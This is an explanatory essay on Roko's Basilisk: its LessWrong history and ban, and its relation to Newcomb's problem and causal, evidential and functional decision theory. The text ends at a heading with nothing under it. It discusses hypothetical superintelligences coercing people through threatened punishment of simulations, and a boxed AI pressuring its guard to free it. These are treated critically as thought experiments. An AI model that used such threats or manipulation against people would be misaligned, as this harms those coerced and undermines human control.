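# Roko's Basilisk as blackmail: the two-box version, Newcomb's problem and the sense of coercion

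## What Roko proposed in 2010

Roko's Basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help to create it. The punishment is meant to bring the machine into being sooner, because people who foresee it will work or pay to avoid it. Hearing the argument makes a person one of those who knew, so some readers have found it unpleasant to learn about. The user Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Other users mostly rejected it. The site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also rejected it, but he deleted the post and banned the topic for five years.

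"The Basilisk" refers to the machine, and "the Basilisk argument" to the reasoning about it. A person complies by working or paying to create the machine, and refuses by doing neither.

### The post of 23 July

Roko wrote for readers who shared his vocabulary. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post by an outside observer, at least four of his premises were nearly unique to LessWrong. Roko used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence comes to far exceed human intelligence. A singleton is one superintelligence that dominates the world afterwards without a rival. Existential risks, or x-risks, are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

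Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to be a "Friendly AI", one that preserves what humans value. He proposed that its goal be coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He has described the proposal as obsolete since 2004, but people still discussed it as a current plan in 2010, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed and often mocking account by critics of LessWrong. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), existed to bring about a Friendly AI and sought donations for the work.

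Roko started from those donations. On 22 July 2010 he posted "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about how giving a great deal to an unusual cause can hurt the giver socially. Friends find the giver odd, and potential partners may stay away for the sake of their future children. Some SIAI donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the couple's money. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which includes the Basilisk among several other ideas.

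In the central passage, which LessWrong's wiki page on the Basilisk reproduces, Roko raised the "ominous possibility" that, if the singularity went well, the singleton "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than 100% of their disposable incomes to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that may be unattractive when the time comes. The prospect of punishment would lead people to give more, which would make a good singularity more likely. Roko thought CEV might do this if it were "an acausal decision-maker", an agent whose choices take account of people who can predict it but never hear from it.

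Roko thought that people who ignored existential risk altogether would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while the same world would be "a living hell" for many of those already trying to help, and he guessed that these would be the least generous half. (This does not quite fit the earlier sentence, in which anyone who held back any disposable income was at risk.) A donor might respond by giving still more, but Roko thought that anyone who reasoned this way was an even likelier target. LessWrong's wiki page explains that someone who has thought the argument through is better placed to simulate the machine's reasoning, and the threat can only work on people who do that. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, calling it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everybody.

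RationalWiki notes that more than 150,000 people die every day and that a Friendly AI could presumably have saved many of them, so by the machine's own standards each day of delay in building it does great harm. The harm of punishing some donors might seem small by comparison. The machine would simulate people from its past to predict what they would do, then punish the simulations for it.

Roko also offered a way out, which retellings usually omit. A worried donor needed only to buy a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to give any winnings to AI research. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome that physics allows happens in some branch of reality, so in some branch the donor would win and donate the money. Roko proposed that this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this himself, he answered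 "sure".

Parts of the idea predate Roko's post. In February 2010, Stuart Armstrong published "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong, in which a confined AI argues that its human guard might be one of its simulations. In March he described "acausal blackmail", a threat that is supposed to work without any communication, because the victim predicts what the threatener will do. He credited the idea to a talk by Yudkowsky at an SIAI workshop on decision theory. According to RationalWiki, people at SIAI were already discussing something like the Basilisk by July, when Roko was an intern there.

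### The argument in steps

Without the lottery ticket and the quantum mechanics, the Basilisk argument runs as follows.

1. A benevolent superintelligence will one day exist and dominate the world.
2. It will want to have existed sooner, because people suffer and die on every day that it is absent.
3. It will be able to identify people who knew about it and refused, and to harm them or copies of them.
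4. If it punishes refusers, more people in its past will foresee this and help to create it.
5. Therefore it will punish refusers.
6. You know this.
7. Therefore you should help to create it.

Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions, and the other five are premises. Step 5 concerns what the machine has reason to do and step 7 what you have reason to do, so a person could accept step 5 and still deny step 7. The first half of the argument depends mostly on step 4, which links a future punishment to past behaviour. Step 7 also relies on a comparison that is not in the list. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 counts as a loss of $5. By that standard, step 7 follows only if the harm of the punishment, multiplied by the probability that refusing brings it about, is greater than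 the burden of helping.

Roko claimed less than this. He wrote that a singleton "may" have precommitted, where step 5 has "will". He also did not conclude that anyone should serve the machine. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) pointed to a comment under the original post in which Gerard objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to SIAI's gates than to increase donations. Roko agreed: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted Yudkowsky's group to replace CEV with a goal "that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers".

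Roko took the first five steps as a description of what a CEV machine might do, found the result intolerable, and concluded that people should not make premise 1 true in that form. As Bensinger explained, the popular reading confuses a conditional with an argument. Someone who says "if we build this machine, it will punish us" may be recommending obedience or, as Roko was, recommending that nobody build it.

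The misreading is easy to understand, though, because Roko stated his objection to CEV most plainly in the comments, while the post itself advised donors on how to escape punishment through what amounts to a cheap way of complying. RationalWiki's editors acknowledge that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV, but they also introduce the Basilisk as a futurist Pascal's wager that suggests people should give money to the cause. (Pascal's wager is the argument that one should live as a believer because the possible reward or punishment after death is so large.) Bensinger noted that accounts describing the Basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone using it to raise funds.

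Some retellings also change the machine's character. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* omits the machine's good intentions. In its version, helping to create the AI guarantees humanity's obsolescence, and refusing may bring eternal punishment. Other popular accounts keep the good intentions. In a Business Insider article that Bensinger quotes, the robots want to make the world a better place and kill people for preventing them from doing so. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* keeps the "positive singularity" and an AI that acts in humanity's interests, and RationalWiki's editors stress that the machine is the Friendly AI.

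Substituting a malevolent machine means that premise 2 needs a different motive, since a benevolent machine would want an earlier start because of the deaths it could have prevented. The substitution also avoids an objection Yudkowsky made to Roko's version, that torture and blackmail are contrary to the human values a CEV machine would be built to serve.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on 24 July, according to Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), a journal article on the thought experiment as implicit religion. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, since only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He also said the right policy was to ignore acausal blackmail altogether, and he doubted that anyone, himself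 included, knew enough to be at risk. Within four hours, according to RationalWiki, he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. In his notice, he mentioned psychological harm to some readers and said he hoped the ideas in the post were false.

In his reply, Yudkowsky wrote that one has to be very clever "to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and a reader who saw only this could easily conclude that he believed Roko. Years later, on Reddit, he gave a different account, which LessWrong's wiki page quotes at length. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be right. He had treated CEV as a red herring and had immediately thought of the whole class of similar scenarios, any one of which might survive the obvious objections. He considered such ideas potential information hazards (information that can harm people because it is spread or known) with no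 benefit to offset the risk. Since Roko himself thought the idea might work, Yudkowsky was indignant that Roko had put it on the public internet. He also admitted that shouting had been foolish and that he should have made his disbelief clear. Elsewhere he called the removal "a huge mistake".

Yudkowsky gave this explanation after the event, and he had a reputation to protect. But it fits his 2010 comment, in which he already doubted that anybody had the knowledge to be in danger and advised ignoring such threats.

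Roko deleted his other posts and left the site, and later said he regretted having learned of these ideas. The moderators kept removing comments about the Basilisk. RationalWiki's editors fairly complain that the deleted threads consisted largely of counterarguments, so anyone who was worried lost access to the material most likely to help. One user protested against the censorship by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time he saw a post deleted, in the hope that this would lead to harmful regulation and so raise existential risk very slightly. People on LessWrong took him seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

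In the first months, users called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post". A commenter, jimrandomh, had compared the idea to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image destroys the minds of people who see it. Langford called the image a basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills. Early in 2011 another user, cousin_it, used the name "Roko's basilisk", which became the usual one.

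The ban drew attention to what it was meant to hide, a pattern known as the Streisand effect. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it, and assured readers that "they really do believe that". RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers then began writing to them for help because almost nowhere else discussed the subject. The editors gave the Basilisk its own article, which was the main public source for several years. A MetaFilter user repeated its claims in June 2014 in a thread titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). A month later Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic xkcd mentioned the Basilisk before the end of the year. LessWrong lifted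 the ban in October 2015 and put up its wiki page, and Bensinger published his correction alongside it.

### Whether LessWrong accepted the argument

Auerbach wrote that the Basilisk endangers only people who hold certain beliefs, and that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above". He described the site's users as "freaked out". Bensinger objected that Auerbach never established how many users believed the argument, if any did. Anyone with a few points of site reputation could post on LessWrong, so the post's appearance there showed only that Roko agreed with it, and the other commenters had promptly rejected his main points. Bensinger thought outsiders had inferred from the ban that users believed the argument, and that the ban had kept users from correcting them. He put much of the blame for this on LessWrong's moderators.

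Accounts of the deleted thread differ. According to RationalWiki, some commenters complained that merely reading Roko's words had made their punishment more likely, which suggests that they found the reasoning persuasive. But the same article, addressing worried readers, says that the original comments include extensive refutations of the idea. Both accounts would fit a thread in which a few people were frightened and more were critical.

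Gwern, a long-standing user, also reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." In 2013 Michael Anissimov, who had been MIRI's advocacy director, said that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. Bensinger thought the press had assumed without evidence that such believers existed. Anissimov was one, but he was complaining that others did not share his view.

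The only figures come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, who were asked whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. Participation was voluntary, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community, and people can feel anxious about an argument without believing it. Still, about one respondent in five had felt some anxiety, which is too many to dismiss the worry as an invention of journalists.

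Later discussion on the site supports Bensinger on the question of belief. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* acknowledges an apparent consensus on LessWrong that this kind of extortion does not work on humans, then argues against it. The older story persists outside the site. In July 2026, the blog West Coast Stat Views still referred to the Basilisk's "True Believers" in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. It quoted the commentator Carl Brown, who cited Yudkowsky's ban and presented the Basilisk as a belief that came from Yudkowsky's website, but acknowledged that some people in the community say they do not believe in any version of it.

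## Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

Roko's argument depends on a future punishment changing what people do beforehand. He thought an "acausal decision-maker" might achieve this because people can predict what it will do. Much of the reasoning behind that idea comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about making a choice that somebody has already predicted. Philosophers had been arguing about the problem for some forty years when Roko posted, and later retellings of the Basilisk use its boxes.

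### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. You face two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a good record has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. It can no longer change what the boxes contain. You know all of this except which prediction it made.

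| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual conditions rule out easy solutions. Nothing you do now can influence the past, and you play only once, so you have no reputation to build. Nozick added that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide at random. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) also requires that you have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction.

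### The argument for each choice

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. One act dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, however the facts that the choice cannot influence turn out. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend can see inside. She already sees either a million dollars or nothing, and in either case you would leave with $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

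Dominance reasoning goes badly wrong without the proviso about influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Two-boxers don't make this mistake, because taking the clear box doesn't change the contents of the opaque one.

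The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. Let s be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. If you one-box, the opaque box is full with probability s, so the expected value is

s × 1,000,000.

If you two-box, the opaque box is full only if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − s. You get the $1,000 in any case, so the expected value is

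(1 − s) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

With s = 0.9, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 for one-boxing and 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000 for two-boxing. The two are equal at s = 0.5005, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when s is above that.

| Accuracy s | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
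| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

So the predictor only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the clear one. If the ratio were ten to one, the required accuracy would rise to 0.55. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, a statistician, would take both himself against such a predictor, but he thinks many people would take only the opaque one.

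The sums rely on s being the right probability for you, given everything you know. Neal illustrates this with a story that other philosophers wrote, apparently to make fun of two-boxers. A game-show oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and both she and the oracle know that such students overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes. She can therefore work out before deciding that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Choosing to one-box would not be evidence that the box is full, so the oracle's 99% record no longer gives her a reason to do it, and she might as well take the $1,000.

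### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Suppose you think the opaque box is full with probability p. Your choice cannot affect whether it is full, so CDT uses the same p for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

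Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act with the highest expected value given that you do it, which is the act that would be the best news. Learning that you had one-boxed would be excellent news, since the opaque box would then probably be full. The formulas with s are EDT's calculation, and they favor taking one box for any s above 0.5005.

EDT has difficulty with acts that are bad signs but do no harm. In an example from Yudkowsky, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Chewing gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of an abscess and 99% of non-chewers do. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everybody is better off chewing, but learning that you had decided to chew would be bad news, because it would suggest that you carry the gene. On a simple reading, EDT recommends not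 chewing, which seems wrong. (The literature more often uses an imaginary lesion that causes both smoking and cancer.) Some defenders of EDT reply that you can already feel your craving for gum, so your decision gives you no further evidence about your genes. This defence has a drawback, because its proponents believe that the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Two-boxers face a different problem, which is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Yudkowsky sums up this reply by comparing the predictor to a superintelligence that pays people for believing that the sky is green. The payment might make the belief profitable, but not reasonable. On the causal view, a one-boxer who finds a million dollars could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

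*Two-boxing is irrational*, a philosophical defence of one-boxing, disputes that last comparison. Someone who has decided to two-box already expects to leave with only a thousand dollars, so only the aim of getting more than she would have got by one-boxing could justify her decision. The paper denies that this aim is intelligible. The argument is unlikely to move a committed causal theorist, because CDT judges every act by comparing its outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

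Causal theorists concede that if you could bind yourself to one-box before the predictor examined you, CDT would recommend it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar way to reconcile the two sides, in which cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational even though one-boxing itself is irrational. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has a similar reason to bind themselves to avoid gum, since no resolution can remove a gene. He takes this as a sign that Newcomb's problem and the gum problem differ in structure even from a causal point of view.

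### Logical decision theories

Logical decision theories treat a choice as the output of a procedure that others may predict or copy. *Newcomb's Problem*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, states their common rule: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the reasoning for a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

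1. You reach your choice by some procedure, which takes your beliefs and goals and produces an act.
2. To predict you, the predictor ran that procedure or an accurate model of it, and found out what it produces when it faces these two boxes.
3. You are now running the same procedure on the same question. Unless the predictor slipped up, your answer will match the one it found, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048.
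4. It is therefore a mistake to imagine yourself two-boxing while the prediction stays as it was. If the procedure produces "take both", it produced "take both" in the predictor's model too, and the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty.
5. The real comparison is between a procedure that produces "take one", worth $990,000, and one that produces "take both", worth $11,000.
6. So you take one box.

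The prediction and the act have the same source, so your decision settles both without anything travelling back in time. Logical decision theory gets the same figures as EDT here, but the two theories differ on the gum. A gene contains no model of your reasoning, so your decision about gum doesn't settle whether you have the gene, and a logical decision theorist chews.

A prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins makes the idea easier to accept. You and somebody who reasons exactly as you do sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. CDT recommends defecting because your choice has no effect on your twin's, so if you both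 follow it, you each get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say the question is how your shared reasoning should conclude, and that it should favour cooperating.

They also reject the charge that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays for the predicted choice, however you arrive at it, and anybody can make that choice. One can invent a predictor that instead pays people for how they decide, such as one that enriches those who always choose the alphabetically first option, but nobody would adopt that rule because of it.

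The weak point is step 4. If your procedure produces "take one", asking what would follow if it produced "take both" is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 came to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of such questions. Their formal version must be given a diagram showing what depends on the procedure's output, and they call working out such diagrams from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The diagram is fairly easy to draw when the predictor holds a near-perfect copy of you. It is much harder to say how far your choice settles the guess of a predictor that models you crudely or has only read your school reports.

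Three theories of this kind come up in discussions of the Basilisk:

- **Timeless decision theory (TDT)**, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, adds the output of your reasoning to an ordinary causal diagram and chooses the output with the best consequences wherever that reasoning takes place.
- **Updateless decision theory (UDT)**, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, chooses a whole policy (a rule for what to do after each thing you might observe) by the beliefs you held before observing anything.
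- **Functional decision theory (FDT)**, from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, asks which output of your decision function, given what you have observed, would lead to the best outcome, although its authors prefer a version that chooses policies, as UDT does.

### When both boxes are transparent

EDT and FDT agree about the original problem but give different answers to a variant by Gary Drescher, in which you can see that both boxes are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

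CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and now EDT does too. Because you can see what is in both boxes, leaving the $1,000 is no longer evidence that the million is there, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, even though you can see that taking it would cost you nothing.

The reason is that the predictor had already predicted what your procedure produces on seeing two full boxes. Suppose it is right 99% of the time, and that anybody who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000. People who would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full average 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. People who would take it average 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, because they hardly ever find the second box full. FDT counts the effect of your answer on whether you would see the million dollars, while EDT takes it as given that you see it.

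Neal notes that looser versions of the problem, in which the predictor forecasts how many boxes you will take, are not entirely coherent. A contrary person who takes both boxes when the second is full and one when it is empty would make every forecast false. Drescher's version avoids this because the predictor forecasts only what you would do if both boxes were full.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes here, and try to weaken that intuition with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT would keep the money. If you know you would do this, you cannot honestly promise to pay, and she leaves you in the desert. Many people feel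 that you should pay, even though the problem has the same structure as the one with the transparent boxes, with the ride in place of the million. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intuitions differ because of how the stories are told, or because people feel they owe something to someone who saved their life. They add that a follower of EDT would, oddly for a rational person, pay for a blindfold before entering the room with the transparent boxes.

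Someone who has already received a threat is in a similar position. They can see the threat and cannot undo it, although the other party may have made it only because it predicted how they would respond. Under EDT, they take the threat as given and compare what would follow from each response, while under FDT they also consider whether a different disposition would have prevented the threat.

### How philosophers divide

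PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 1,071 professional philosophers answered the question on Newcomb's problem in the 2020 survey. Of these, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% chose one box, and 30.8% gave some other answer. (The total is slightly over 100% because people could pick more than one.) The other 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists were much less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that tabulates the answers by field, 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. That is a small group, and a majority among specialists does not settle which choice is right.

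Two papers from 2026 address how the predictor makes its predictions, which the usual story leaves open. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor would not require science-fiction technology. It could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and record how often people in each category had taken one box. You would not know what the records showed, so your own choice would be evidence about people like you and therefore about what is in the box. Neal thinks that understanding this method makes it clear that you should take both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 would not change the records. FDT might well give the same answer, since a table of statistics is more like the gene than like a copy of your reasoning.

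Neal thinks near-perfect prediction, by contrast, would require simulating your thoughts in detail. If the right pattern of thought is enough for consciousness, the simulated person would be conscious too, and you could not tell whether you were that person or the original. If you were the simulation, your choice would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If you think the two possibilities are equally likely and you care what the original receives, even CDT recommends one-boxing, because it gives up $1,000 if you are the original but gets the original $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer throughout, and he thinks the disagreement has lasted because people haven't viewed the problem in concrete terms, where common sense can guide the choice.

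Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches a related result by asking which theory a policymaker should teach a whole population. Followers of CDT take both boxes and followers of EDT take one. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Teaching CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor looks only at things that the teaching cannot change, such as age, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the predictor can pick up signs of how people reason, for instance from their eye movements or brain activity, EDT does better as long as Δ exceeds 0.001.

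This gives a definite meaning to the claim that one theory "does better", which Sjölander complains is often left vague by decision theorists. It probably won't persuade a two-boxer, because the policymaker acts before the predictor does. A causal theorist can agree that EDT is the better theory to teach and still advise anyone already facing the boxes to take both.

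## The two-box version of the Basilisk, and how well it fits Newcomb's problem

Popular accounts often present the Basilisk as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the machine is the predictor and you choose between the boxes. The best-known is David Auerbach's July 2014 article in Slate. The comparison helps explain where Roko's ideas came from, but it describes the choice badly. The two problems match better if you are the predictor and the machine chooses.

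### Auerbach's boxes

Auerbach began with Newcomb's problem, with an alien and its supercomputer as the predictor. He reported that TDT advises taking only Box B, the opaque one, even if the alien first opens it and shows you it is empty. His simplest explanation was that the computer has to simulate you in order to predict you. You might be that simulation, and if you take the empty box now, the real you will find a million dollars.

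LessWrong's readers disagreed about this passage in a thread from the same month, *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*. One was impressed by the account of TDT and thought a grandmother could follow it. Another objected that the computer need not simulate the universe, and that showing a simulated person an empty box would reveal little about what the real person does with a closed one. That objection is correct under the rule Auerbach described, where the computer predicts a choice made without knowing what is in Box B. His advice about the empty box makes sense only if the computer also considers what you would do after seeing it empty. A third reader compared the article to high-school chemistry, which gets details wrong but doesn't seriously misrepresent the subject.

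Auerbach's text, which a wargaming forum reposted under the title *Roko's basilisk*, then applies the same idea to the Basilisk. Perhaps you are in a simulation that the Basilisk is running, and it is offering you a modified version of the boxes. If you take only Box B, it will contain eternal torment, because the Basilisk would rather you took both. On this argument, you had better devote your life to creating the Basilisk.

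Lucia (2017), in *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, retells the two-box story and lists Auerbach's article as a resource. In this version, Box A contains helping to create the AI, and Box B contains either nothing or suffering for all eternity. So taking both boxes means complying, and taking only Box B means refusing.

In Auerbach's version, the machine "has told you" what Box B will contain, whereas nobody in Roko's story receives a message. Auerbach also wrote that the torment is in Box B if you take only that box, so the contents depend on your choice. In Newcomb's problem, an earlier prediction determines the contents, and your choice can no longer affect them.

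The Conversation repeats the comparison more loosely. It describes a predictor that already knows which box the player will choose, then says that "in the same way" a person who hears of the Basilisk must decide whether to help create it or to stall it. In this version, the two cases share little more than a person facing a choice and a very knowledgeable being.

### The choice as a table

Without the boxes, you can comply or refuse, and a machine that punishes refusers either will or will not exist one day. Let c be what you lose by complying and D what you lose if you are punished.

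| | A punishing machine will exist | No punishing machine will exist |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −c | −c |
| Refuse | −D | 0 |

If the machine will exist, complying is better as long as D is greater than c. If it won't, refusing is better, because by complying you would lose c and gain nothing. So neither option dominates the other.

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle because dominance and the predictor's record support different choices. The Basilisk table has no such conflict, because neither option dominates the other.

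What remains is more like a decision about insurance, in which you either pay a premium or accept a risk. Let p be the probability that a punishing machine will exist if you refuse. Complying has a value of −c and refusing has an expected value of −pD, so complying is better only if

pD > c, or equivalently p > c/D.

Suppose complying would be as bad for you as losing $10,000 and the punishment as bad as losing $10,000,000. Then complying has the higher expected value only if p is above one in a thousand. People can disagree about p, or about whether to trust this kind of calculation when D is enormous, but they don't have to settle Newcomb's problem first.

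The columns also differ from Newcomb's in that your choice affects how likely they are. Complying means trying to bring the machine into existence, which makes the first column more likely, whereas your choice in Newcomb's problem could not affect the prediction. Dominance reasoning would therefore be unsafe here even if one row were better in both columns, as it is for the student who sees no point in studying.

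CDT and EDT may give slightly different values for p. A causal theorist asks how likely the machine would be without your help. An evidential theorist also treats your refusal as evidence that people like you will refuse, and so assigns the machine a slightly lower probability. If the theories differ at all, then, EDT is more favourable to refusing. Their advice differs only when c/D falls between the two values of p.

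The Conversation says that the paradox depends on whether the player believes the supercomputer is infallible, and that the Basilisk depends entirely on whether you believe in it at all. This is reasonable for the Basilisk, since p is the main thing in dispute, but it is a poor account of Newcomb's problem, because two-boxers can accept that the predictor is almost always right and still take both boxes.

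### A machine that can look up what you did

Newcomb's predictor has to act before you choose, whereas the Basilisk acts afterwards, perhaps centuries later, and could consult records of your donations and your work. Where the records are poor, it might have to reconstruct what you did, but it would still be investigating a choice you had already made.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, devised a variant that shows why this matters to CDT. You don't know whether the predictor has already filled Box B on the basis of a prediction, or will wait, watch you choose, and put in the million only if you take Box B alone. It moves first about half the time. A second predictor, with an excellent record of predicting both of you, then tells you that one of these is true:

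- You will take both boxes, and the first predictor will move after you.
- You will take only Box B, and the first predictor has already moved.

Someone who ignores the causal question takes only Box B and leaves with a million dollars. A causal decision theorist can go back and forth indefinitely. If she expects to take both boxes, she should think that the predictor is waiting to see what she does. Taking both would then cause Box B to be empty, so she should take only Box B. But if she expects to take only Box B, she should think that its contents are already settled, so she should take both.

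CDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor has already acted, but only Box B if the predictor is waiting to see what you do. The Basilisk is like the predictor that waits, and you know that it acts after you. If you follow CDT and are already convinced that the machine will exist and punish refusers, you have an ordinary causal reason to comply, because refusing would lead to punishment in the same way that parking illegally leads to a fine.

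Not everybody accepts that the order matters. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the paradox would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only Box B because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.) Call your choice y and the prediction g. Probability theory allows two ways of writing how likely each combination is:

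P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Here P(g | y) is the probability of the prediction given the choice, and P(y | g) is the probability of the choice given the prediction. Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

Fearful uses the first equation. You control P(y), how likely you are to make each choice, and the predictor controls P(g | y), how its prediction varies with your choice. If the predictor is accurate, you do best by taking only Box B. Realist uses the second equation. The predictor controls P(g), and you control P(y | g), which is the same for every prediction because you don't know the prediction when you choose, so you do best by taking both boxes.

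Each answer is correct for its own game, but the two games are incompatible. If you take both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction is, the predictor cannot be right every time, so Realist's kind of freedom rules out Fearful's perfect predictor. Wolpert and Benford show that a similar conflict occurs at almost any level of accuracy. They conclude that Newcomb's problem appears paradoxical because the usual story doesn't specify which game you are playing.

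Neither equation refers to time, so acting after you choose doesn't by itself distinguish the Basilisk from Newcomb's predictor. If a being guessed your choice afterwards without looking, people could still argue over whether you were in Fearful's game or Realist's. But the Basilisk can look at what you did and treat you accordingly, which rules out Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford note that in conventional game theory, Fearful's version becomes a game in which you move first and the other player responds after observing you, and that this contradicts Newcomb's stipulations. The table of complying and refusing describes a game of that kind.

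This also complicates Auerbach's claim that the Basilisk is no threat to people who reject the theories behind it. If you were sure of the punishment, CDT would give you a reason to comply, so rejecting TDT would not protect you. But if nobody had proposed a theory like TDT, you would have much less reason to expect the punishment. As LessWrong's page on the Basilisk explains, a machine that followed CDT would not waste resources punishing people for a past decision. So the argument works only if the machine follows an unusual decision theory, though the person it threatens can follow any of the usual ones.

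### Which choice is one-boxing?

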